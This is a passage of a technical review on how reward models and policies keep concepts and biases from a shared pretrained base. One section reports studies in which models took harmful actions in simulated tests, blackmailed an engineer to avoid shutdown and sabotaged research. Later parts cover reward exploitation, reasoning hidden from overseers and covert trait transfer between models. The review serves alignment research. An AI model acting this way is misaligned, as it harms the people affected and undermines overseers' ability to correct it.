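The same developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Llama. Among one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such differences are general and where they come from.

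Researchers gave 54 versions of a question to ten leading public reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The candidate answers came from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled of words related to two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

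For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern was reversed. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). A model that simply gave high scores to familiar words would not have produced this reversal, because it would have ranked the same words highly in both cases. In a second dictionary, of moral terms, words about care showed the reversal, but words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not, so those rankings may partly reflect familiarity.

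Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models, both pretrained and chat versions, gave to the words as answers. They also compared 21 pairs of chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In every pair, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to the Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

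To rule out differences in training, they trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stabilised about a third of the way through. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to overcome most of it. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma ones, and still differed from both the Gemma and Llama models after 100,000 comparisons.

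Two existing reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a term that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text and may have preserved the backbone's biases too. Christian and colleagues' own runs used low-rank fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning might need less data to close the gap. They also tested mainly one-word answers, although earlier work found similar patterns in multi-token answers.

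These experiments measured scores, not internal features, but their results are hard to explain unless much of the base model survives reward training. Abilities also survive. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, compares reward models trained from different starting points. The best one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a model known for mathematics, chose the correct mathematical answer 71.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the best one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is ten times larger.

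Some interpretability methods depend on a model keeping its concepts through further training. *SteerRM* (2026), for example, examines reward models using sparse autoencoders of 131,072 features each that other researchers had trained on the original Llama 3.1 8B. This approach can work well only if reward training leaves the original features roughly in place.

Preference data can still determine how a reward model uses a concept. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes features that strongly affected the scores of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The model penalised web addresses and the phrase "I don't know". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. A commenter then found 940 comparisons in the training data where only the rejected answer contained a web address, and 199 where only the chosen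 answer did. The model probably learned the concept of a web address in pretraining, but people's choices taught it to give answers containing one a lower score.

### What actors and critics keep

Less is known about what a network keeps when it learns to act from a reward model's scores. The closest detailed evidence comes from game agents with an actor (the policy) and a critic (which predicts future reward). *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compares agents whose actor and critic share layers with agents that have a separate network for each. The agents played Procgen, a collection of 16 games, including CoinRun, with randomly generated levels.

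The table compares the mutual information in the features of each separate network with that in the features of a shared body. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
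| Whether two moments are successive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary assembly line. An agent inspects parts one at a time and must accept good ones and reject defective ones. A right decision earns a higher reward than a wrong one, and the episode ends early if the agent accepts a defective part. Levels differ in the number of parts and their specifications.

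The actor only needs to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. The critic needs to predict the remaining reward. If each right decision earns 1 and later rewards count in full, a perfect inspector with three parts left will earn 3, whether or not the next part is defective. The critic can therefore encode only the number of parts left. An actor with only the critic's features could not tell good parts from bad ones, so its best policy would be to reject everything, which keeps the episode going.

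Sharing features can also make a policy worse in new levels. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from another Procgen game, Ninja. Two levels open with equivalent scenes, and the agent should move right in both. A standard agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, earning 10 points at the end of each. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99, the opening scene is worth about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one.

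The critic does not observe the level's length, but it can learn that the short level has a black background and the long one a blue background. If the actor uses the same features, it may also rely on the background, and then do badly in levels that look different. Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained a separate critic. They also trained the policy's network to predict the advantage, which depends less on the level's length, and discouraged it from representing progress through a level. On unseen levels, their agent scored 64% more than a standard agent with a shared body, and the strongest rival method scored 52% more than the standard agent. The rival method did better than theirs on the training levels.

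Researchers disagree about whether separating the actor and critic networks is enough to improve training. Raileanu and Fergus cite experiments in which separation made training drastically worse, and argue that the actor needs the critic's steadier training signal to learn useful features. Garcin and colleagues found that separate networks outperformed even a shared one with four times as many parameters. A pretrained policy should depend less on the critic's signal, since it already has useful features. This is consistent with Stiennon and colleagues' finding that their language models earned more reward with a separate critic.

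These results apply only indirectly to reward models, because a critic predicts future reward and a reward model scores what the policy has done. How much scoring and acting have in common depends on the task. To score a decision on the assembly line, a reward model would have to detect whether the part was defective, as the actor must. It would therefore have more in common with the actor than the critic does. In Ninja, a reward model would only have to detect that the agent had reached the goal, while the actor also has to deal with bombs and platforms.

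The game networks also started from random weights, so their differences do not show that training would make two copies of a network diverge if that network already had the concepts it needed.

A more directly relevant finding from Garcin and colleagues concerns separate critics, which influence the actor only through numbers, as a reward model does. The separate actor's features contained 37% more information about future reward than a shared body's did. This was because the critic's numbers had changed which situations the agent visited, and those situations contained more information about future reward. The proportion of information that the actor extracted from the images it received did not change significantly. At least with the standard algorithm they used, the critic had not taught the actor to extract the information that the critic itself used. If reward models work in a similar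 way, a policy's features could come to resemble those of its reward model just because the scores have changed what the policy writes.

### What pretrained policies keep

Pretrained language models appear to change much less when they learn from rewards. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on the same mathematics data. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers, and the other by imitating complete solutions. They repeated this with several models from the Qwen and Llama families.

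They compared the results with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several models at once. The crosscoder gives every feature a separate output vector for each model, and the size of the vector indicates how much the feature contributes there. If the sizes are a in the original model and b in the trained copy, the feature's score is

b / (a + b).

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a score of 1 means only the trained copy has it. After both kinds of training, most features scored close to 0.5. Imitation also added many features that belonged almost entirely to the trained copy, and removed some that the original had. Reinforcement learning added or removed few features.

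The policy had also improved on tests outside mathematics. Shi and colleagues found 50 features that were consistently more active in the policy than in the original Qwen3-4B on questions that the original got wrong and the policy got right. Setting these features to zero made the policy fail 14–46% of those questions, depending on the test. Amplifying them in the original model corrected 21–38% of its answers. The second result may overstate the features' importance, because the original had answered all these multiple-choice questions incorrectly, and any intervention that changed its answers would have corrected some by luck. Together, the results still suggest that reinforcement learning had strengthened features the model already had.

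The crosscoder may have underestimated how much the models had in common. Shi and colleagues kept its features sparse with a type of penalty that can make shared features appear to belong to only one model, as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes.

*PRISM* (2026) reached the same conclusion with a coarser comparison. It ran the same texts through language models before and after reinforcement learning and compared the geometry of their hidden states. The two sets of states were nearly identical, and nearly all the change from the base model had happened in an earlier stage of training. But the comparison averaged the hidden states over each text, so it could miss a small change with a large effect on behaviour.

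Both copies of a model thus seem to keep most of their pretrained concepts, at least in the weak sense that the concepts are still available to them. However, Shi and colleagues did not use a reward model, so we cannot tell from their features whether a policy comes to rely on the same concepts as the network that scores it.

### Comparing the policy with its reward

No published work appears to compare a reward model with the policy trained on it, feature by feature. The nearest attempt compares a policy's internal states with the feedback used to train it. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). A program added up the ratings in each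 text, divided the total by 5, and limited the result to between −10 and 10.

The researchers then wanted to estimate the reward from the policy's hidden states alone:

1. They trained sparse autoencoders on the layers that had changed most during training.
2. They collected sets of three sentences that differed only in tone, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful".
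3. They measured how far the features for the positive and negative sentences lay from those for the neutral one, counting the first distance as positive and the second as negative.
4. They trained a probe to predict these distances from the features, and compared its predictions with the ratings people had given the words.

If people rated "precious" as positive but the probe's prediction was negative, the policy would have learned something different from what the feedback rewarded. Marks and colleagues also used GPT-4 to describe the features and checked whether the ones the probe relied on were relevant to the task.

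This design can reveal mismatches between the feedback and what the policy represents. But a pretrained model can already distinguish "great" from "awful", so an accurate probe alone would not show that the reward taught the policy anything. The design also cannot show whether a policy takes concepts from a reward model, because the reward came from a word list. In two other tasks, the researchers trained policies directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

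Shi and colleagues' method could be adapted to make the missing comparison between a reward model and a policy. They also trained a crosscoder on three models at once, the original and its two trained copies. Replacing the copy trained by imitation with a reward model would show which features the reward model and the policy had each kept, lost or gained. Researchers would then need to remove a shared feature from each network in turn. If this changed both the reward model's scores and the policy's behaviour in new situations, both would be relying on the same concept, not just representing it.

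### Errors that the scorer and the policy share

If both copies keep the concepts of their base model, they are also likely to keep its biases. Christian and colleagues cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues, which found a similar pattern in language models during RLHF. The choice of base model affected the models' values most at the start, and the gap between models with different bases narrowed during training but did not close.

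The bias can then affect the policy twice, because the ideal policy described earlier depends on both the starting model and the reward. Suppose a Gemma-like policy would answer "Love" 80% of the time and "Freedom" 20%, and that people have no preference between them. An unbiased reward model would give both answers the same score, so these percentages would not change. If a reward model from the same base scores "Love" 1 point higher, it strengthens the policy's bias, and with β = 1 the ideal policy says "Love" 92% of the time. If a reward model from another base scores "Freedom" 1 point higher, it is also biased, but it partly offsets the policy's bias and the figure falls to 60%.

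Experiments show that networks with a common origin make similar mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), one reward model picked the best of several answers, and other reward models scored its choice. Those fine-tuned from the same pretraining run as the first gave significantly higher scores than those from a different run. Reward models from the same run therefore tended to overrate the same answers. This makes them poor checks on one another, since a policy that learned to exploit one model's errors would often exploit the others' too.

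*RewardBench 2* reports a related bias towards a model's own writing. When reward models scored answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, they ranked the answers of their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant. If a policy has a recurring flaw in style or reasoning, a reward model built on the same base may therefore penalize it less than an unrelated one would.

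But a reward model that matches the policy poorly can also cause problems. *It Takes Two* (2024) shows that removing training data on which the two are mismatched improves RLHF. Its measure of mismatch accounts for how likely the reward model is to misjudge an answer and how likely the policy is to write it. An error in the reward model does little harm if the policy never writes an answer that triggers it. A common origin could reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more likely to occur on answers the policy tends to write.

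The strongest evidence that a close match helps comes from *RewardBench 2*, which used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, an open chat model based on Llama 3.1. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tests. When the reward models also started from Tulu and had suitable training data, it scored about as well as an existing version that was trained on the same preferences without a separate reward model and averaged 60.3. Quite large differences in the reward models' accuracy had little effect. Tulu scored significantly worse when the reward models started from Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1, even though some of these were among the most accurate.

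The mismatched reward models were still useful for picking the best of 16 answers that Tulu had already written, but training Tulu on their scores often failed to improve it. A closely related reward model therefore has a real advantage in training, but it is not clear that the advantage comes from shared pretraining, because Tulu and Meta's chat model both come from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The nine tests measured how well the policy performed, so they cannot show whether the better-matched reward models gave it a different goal or just made it more capable.

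## Whether one model acts on the judgements it can make

In URPO, a single model generates answers and scores them, so the policy and its grader have the same weights, whereas two copies of a checkpoint can diverge in training. If a shared backbone is enough to make a policy pursue what its grader recognises, the effect should be strongest in a model like this. However, a model may be able to make a judgement when prompted and still not use it when choosing its next action.

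### The reward inside a policy

Any policy trained from a known starting model already assigns scores to answers. To find them, Rafailov and colleagues take the formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and then normalises, and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the starting model. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. What remains is the implicit reward:

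implicit reward = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

In the earlier example with β = 1, the probabilities of two answers with rewards of 0 and 2 went from 90% and 10% to about 55% and 45%. Their implicit rewards are log(0.55/0.9), or about −0.49, and log(0.45/0.1), or about 1.51. Each is about 0.49 below the original reward, so the difference between them is still 2. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward function, up to an amount that is the same for all answers to a prompt.

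Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the implicit reward into the usual loss for reward models and adjusts the policy's weights to minimise that loss. Each step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with most weight on the pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly. The same network serves as both policy and reward model, so training uses no separate scorer and no reinforcement learning.

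Such a model can rate an answer highly and still rarely write it, because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed, and a probability can rise a great deal and stay tiny. Suppose training raises one answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million and lowers another's from 90% to 45%. With β = 1, the first answer has an implicit reward of about 6.9 and the second about −0.7, so the model rates the first far higher even though it almost never writes it. This could not happen with the score described earlier, which added up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens without subtracting those of a reference policy.

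### One network, two scores

A language model can therefore serve as a reward model in two ways. An explicit reward model, the standard design, adds a linear layer to the backbone. An implicit reward model uses the formula above. Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models usually judge new answers less accurately than explicit ones. To find out why such a small difference in design matters, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss.

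The researchers first tested a simple case, using prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, marked as chosen, and four that disagreed, marked as rejected. Both the explicit and the implicit reward models learned to rank these answers perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers replaced the answers with paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they almost always preferred disagreement when it appeared in unfamiliar words.

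The larger experiments used six chat models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models was trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons on general requests, and the other on RewardMATH, a collection about mathematics. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test answers and translated them into French and Spanish. The table gives the average accuracy.

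| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | New examples from the same collection | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General requests | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General requests | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
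| Mathematics | General requests and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, in one case by 47 percentage points, while the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed. The implicit models' advantage on new subjects comes entirely from those trained on general requests, because after training on mathematics both kinds performed close to chance on other subjects. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this advantage to future work.

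They also ruled out two simpler explanations. Explicit models kept their advantage even when trained on the hidden states at every token. An implicit reward depends on all these states, including those in the middle of the answer that cannot reflect its full meaning. The gap also remained when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward.

A third kind of reward model more closely resembles a model judging its own answers. The researchers asked the language model whether an answer was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Their main conclusions about explicit reward models held for this kind too. A network may therefore judge an answer by its meaning when asked about it, while the probabilities it uses to write answers depend more on particular words.

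### Why answer probabilities follow the words

To explain the difference, Razin and colleagues work out how one training step on one comparison changes the score of some other answer. They assume that the backbone stays fixed and only the output layer learns. For an explicit reward model, the change is

η g × ⟨h(new), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩,

where h is the hidden state after the prompt and the full answer, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and g is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The words of the new answer matter only through its hidden state. If the backbone gives "I agree" and "That's my view too" similar hidden states, raising the score of one raises the score of the other by nearly as much.

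For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in the training answer. Each term is again a dot product of hidden states, but with a coefficient that depends on the two tokens:

ρ = [1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − p(new token) − p(training token) + overlap.

The first probability is the one the model assigns to the new token at the training token's position, and the second is the one it assigns to the training token at the new token's position. The overlap is the dot product of the model's probability distributions at those two positions. Terms from the chosen answer add to the new answer's score, and terms from the rejected answer subtract from it.

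Suppose that, at some position, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 50%, "Sure" 40% and "No" 10%. The overlap of this distribution with itself is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If "Yes" is the chosen answer, its coefficient with itself is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, so its score rises. The coefficient for "Sure" is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48, so its score falls, although it means the same thing as "Yes". The coefficient for "No" is −0.1 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.18, so this part of the update lowers "Sure" more than "No", because "Sure" was more likely.

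Razin and colleagues also prove that, when answers are one token long and the backbone is again fixed, an implicit reward model ranks two tokens that never appeared in training no better than chance, however long it trains. Training on a comparison changes the output weights only for the chosen and rejected tokens, so the difference in implicit reward between two unseen tokens stays at zero, where it started. An explicit reward model trained on the same data can rank them correctly if the backbone's hidden states separate good answers from bad ones in a way that carries over to the new tokens.

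The proofs make assumptions that don't hold in real training, but the experiments trained every weight on answers of ordinary length and found the same pattern. The experiments are some of the clearest evidence that a shared backbone does not determine which of its concepts a network learns to rely on. Both kinds of model started with the same hidden states, in which agreement and disagreement were easy to tell apart. Training the linear layer used that distinction, while training the answer probabilities mostly did not.

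Reinforcement learning also works through answer probabilities, so a single update should depend on wording in much the same way. But the policy keeps sampling answers during training, and when it writes "Sure", the explicit reward model scores that answer too. If the reward model recognises the paraphrase, its score can correct the policy, but only on answers that the policy samples.

### Judging without being able to act

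Razin and colleagues considered another explanation before settling on wording as the cause. Raising the implicit reward of a correct answer means making that answer more probable, so it seems that an implicit reward model must learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them. If producing them is harder, its judgements should be worse.

Razin and colleagues prove that this does not follow. Suppose a policy's implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one by at least δ. Such a policy can exist even if, for every prompt,

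P(correct answer) ≤ P_ref(correct answer) × exp(δ/β),

where P_ref is the reference policy's chance of a correct answer. The ideal-policy formula shows why. Give every correct answer a reward of δ and every incorrect one a reward of 0, and the ideal policy multiplies the probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β) before it normalises. With δ = 2 and β = 1, the factor is about 7.4. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a policy that judges perfectly need find one only about seven times in a billion. The factor grows quickly as β shrinks, to about 485 million when β = 0.1, but it does not grow with the size of the problem, whereas on many problems the chance of guessing a correct answer keeps falling as the problem gets larger.

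They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph (a set of points, some joined by links) that visit every point once and return to the start. A proposed route is easy to check by confirming that each of its links exists. But no fast general method for finding such a route exists unless P = NP, meaning that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Each prompt described a graph, and the two answers in each pair listed the graph's points in different orders, only one of which formed a cycle.

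The researchers trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a small language model. On new graphs, the implicit model picked the correct route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. When the researchers had the implicit model write its own routes, none were correct, even for the graphs it had trained on.

The same weights thus judged almost perfectly but failed completely at the corresponding task. However, this was a failure of ability, and goal misgeneralization concerns competent policies. A model's inability to find a Hamiltonian cycle is little evidence of what it would pursue if it could find one. The experiment is still evidence against any argument that a network will bring about good outcomes simply because it recognises them.

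### Why a separate reward model still helps

If a policy can be its own reward model, it is unclear what developers gain by training a second network. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* begins by proving that they gain nothing in an ideal case. The proof assumes that training finds exact optima and that every available reward model gives the same scores as the log-probabilities of some available policy, and vice versa. Fitting a reward model to the comparisons then means choosing the scores that make people's choices most probable, and fitting a policy directly means choosing from the same set of scores by the same criterion. Reinforcement learning only converts the chosen scores into the matching policy, so both methods have the same set of optimal policies. A similar result holds for DPO with a reference policy, if the class of policies also contains the best solutions.

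The reward model also can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it, but in practice it still helps. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare the results with human-written summaries. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons. Ordinary DPO raised the win rate of the model with 1.4 billion parameters from 26.2% to 49.7%, and a second pass over the data raised it to 52.2%. In another run, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post after one pass of DPO. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. This raised the win rate to 59.3% with no further human data. With 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate was 54.9% for ordinary DPO and 59.4% after the extra round.

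The scorer had therefore learned something useful that the policy had not, although both started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons. The scorer's scores on the policy's own summaries did improve the policy, at least on posts like those in training.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* explains the improvement by the relative difficulty of the two tasks. If judging a summary is simpler than writing one, a network needs fewer comparisons to learn to judge. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best according to some simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible policies. In support, the researchers found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size, and that a much larger one was no better. The explanation also predicts that the advantage should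 disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested this in two ways:

- They shortened the summaries to two words, which makes writing simpler. The extra round with the reward model then raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
- They replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary that the model never sees. A judge would almost have to know the reference, and a model that knew it could simply copy it. The score went from 0.354 to 0.352.

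Both results fit the prediction, but the tests also changed things other than the relative difficulty. GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the preferences about two-word summaries. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without access to the reference may be inaccurate, and inaccurate scores would not help a policy, whatever made them inaccurate.

The researchers extend their explanation to the lower accuracy of implicit reward models, which they say have to learn something equivalent to a policy. Razin and colleagues dispute this extension. Finding a Hamiltonian cycle is much harder than checking one, yet their implicit model judged cycles slightly better than their explicit model did. They also used their own explanation to make a more specific prediction, that changes of wording would hurt implicit models most, and it held across several model families. Their explanation better accounts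 for the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of reward model, but it does not refute the claim that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Both effects could contribute to the advantage of training with a separate reward model.

### From judgement to conduct

A model that handles summaries or graphs worse than it judges them may only lack skill. The gap matters more for safety when a model can act on its judgement but doesn't. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often took actions in simulated tests that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. It found similar results in other developers' models. These models had a concept of harm, but it did not reliably steer their actions. A model may also judge an action differently during a task than when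 asked about it.

Training can narrow this gap. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic on fictional scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of similar scenarios in which an assistant faced such a temptation and did not give in, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. Choosing the examples by the scores of the preference model that Anthropic used in RLHF worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging what was appropriate in such situations, so here the grader and the policy seem to have shared a weakness. Training on examples in which the assistant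 also reasoned about its values and ethics lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which the user, rather than the model, faced an ethical dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the best result above, which took 85 million. The model practised advising other people in conversation, and its own conduct improved in scenarios where it acted with tools.

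Beyond these three tests, the advice-trained model also had the best overall score of the models compared on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misconduct. Training on close copies of the test scenarios lowered the rate of misconduct on the tests but not in separate audits.

This result depended heavily on the content of the advice. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. After training on advice without this step, the rate was 19%, little better than before training. It is less clear how the advice affected the model's own conduct. The model may have learned to apply its judgement to its own actions, or the advice may have strengthened a general character that behaves well both when advising and when acting, much as bad advice about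 cars strengthened a malicious character in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

Some other results favour the second explanation. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and relied on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in stories. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Even after such training, the model answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently. It could describe the values of the character it was meant to be without fully adopting them.

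This is good evidence that judgements can affect actions within one network, but the transfer came from training on complete written answers, which contain the reasons for a judgement as well as the verdict, rather than from scores. Kutasov and colleagues mention using the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects, but give no figures for the advice data. The benefits of the constitution documents did last through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The researchers do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in training that encourages it.

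Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The failure of training on close copies of the tests fits this description, and the advice data looks like an exception that took many attempts to find. Lindsey adds that investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Its written reasoning may not reveal this, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Researchers may have to examine a model's hidden states to find out whether it judged an action harmful when it acted.

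## Whether scores alone can carry a judge's concepts

The advice data changed Claude's behavior by giving it complete written answers to learn from. In the standard procedure, a policy gets only a score for each answer, so the information in those scores limits what it can learn from its judge.

### How much information a score contains

A pass-or-fail reward contains at most one bit of information per episode. If a fraction p of episodes pass, the average is

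H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when half the episodes pass, but only about 0.29 bits when 5% pass, because most results are failures and so are easy to predict.

At 0.29 bits per episode, rewards can select a concept the policy already has in far fewer episodes than they can teach it a new one. Selecting one of the 2.1 million features that Wang and colleagues extracted from GPT-4o takes about 21 bits, or 73 episodes. If the policy lacked the feature, it would have to learn a new direction in its hidden states. With 4,096 entries in a hidden state, even one bit per entry would take more than 14,000 episodes, and the policy would still need layers that compute the feature from text. Real training uses rewards much less efficiently, so both would take more episodes in practice.

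Scores could still transmit a judge's concepts in principle, since a million such episodes could contain about 290,000 bits. A policy also learns from what it observes, so an agent that sees thousands of coins might form the concept of a coin without learning it from the reward. But in confounded training, the rewards contain no information about whether the grader uses the intended goal or the proxy, however long training lasts.

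Finer scores can carry more information. A rating from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits, and a ranking of eight answers carries up to log₂(8!), or about 15.3 bits. Some of this extra information may reflect preferences unrelated to what the developers asked the judge to assess.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can acquire another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model in its prompt that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a student model on these numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

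The effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the link between cats and certain numbers is an accident of the teacher's weights. A student with the same weights has the same link, so training on the numbers can give it the trait, while a different network may link those numbers to something else. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the effect.

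Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, demonstrate the same effect in small networks, both quantum and conventional. The conventional teacher and student start with identical random weights and have 16 outputs each, ten for recognising handwritten digits and six spare. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student trains only on random noise, learning to match the teacher's six spare outputs, yet it ends up recognising digits almost as well. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out that in this kind of experiment the teacher's training never targets the spare outputs, which change only because the backbone beneath them changes.

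### The theorem and its limits

Cloud and colleagues proved that some transfer must occur under certain conditions, and Zhang and Chen set out the core of the argument. Let both networks start with weights θ₀, and let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights as it learns its trait. J is the matrix of derivatives, at θ₀, of the outputs that the student will imitate. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs have changed by about JΔ. One gradient step towards matching them changes the student's weights by

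δ ∝ JᵀJΔ.

The overlap between the two changes is then

Δ · δ ∝ Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student's first step therefore goes partly in the same direction as the teacher's change, provided that change altered the outputs the student imitates. If the teacher's change was one small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss, even though the student was never trained on the teacher's data.

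Suppose a network's only output is the sum of two weights. If the teacher's weights rise by 0.3 and 0.1, its output rises by 0.4, and a student that imitates the output raises both its weights. If the teacher's weights instead change by 0.2 and −0.2, the output stays the same, so the student learns nothing.

The proof covers only the first step, and it assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights, that the changes are small, and that the student imitates the teacher's outputs. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, students improved at first as the teacher moved further from the starting point, then got worse when it moved too far.

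What a student learns also depends on which of the teacher's outputs it imitates. In another experiment, Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing while still reading digits correctly. The student imitated only the teacher's digit outputs. A student with a very narrow conventional network made the clothing error 41% as often as the teacher. The proportion was lower in wider networks and close to zero in convolutional networks. Ordinary task outputs may therefore reveal little about what else a conventional network has learned.

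In language models, the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning failed to transfer a trait in any of three models. Low-rank fine-tuning succeeded, but only with an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites a later finding that transfer occurs at every rank of low-rank fine-tuning if researchers tune the learning rate and the amount of data.

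None of this guarantees that a trait can pass through rewards. The proof relies on the student imitating its teacher's outputs, but in reinforcement learning the student gets only scores of its own answers.

### A judge that gives only scores

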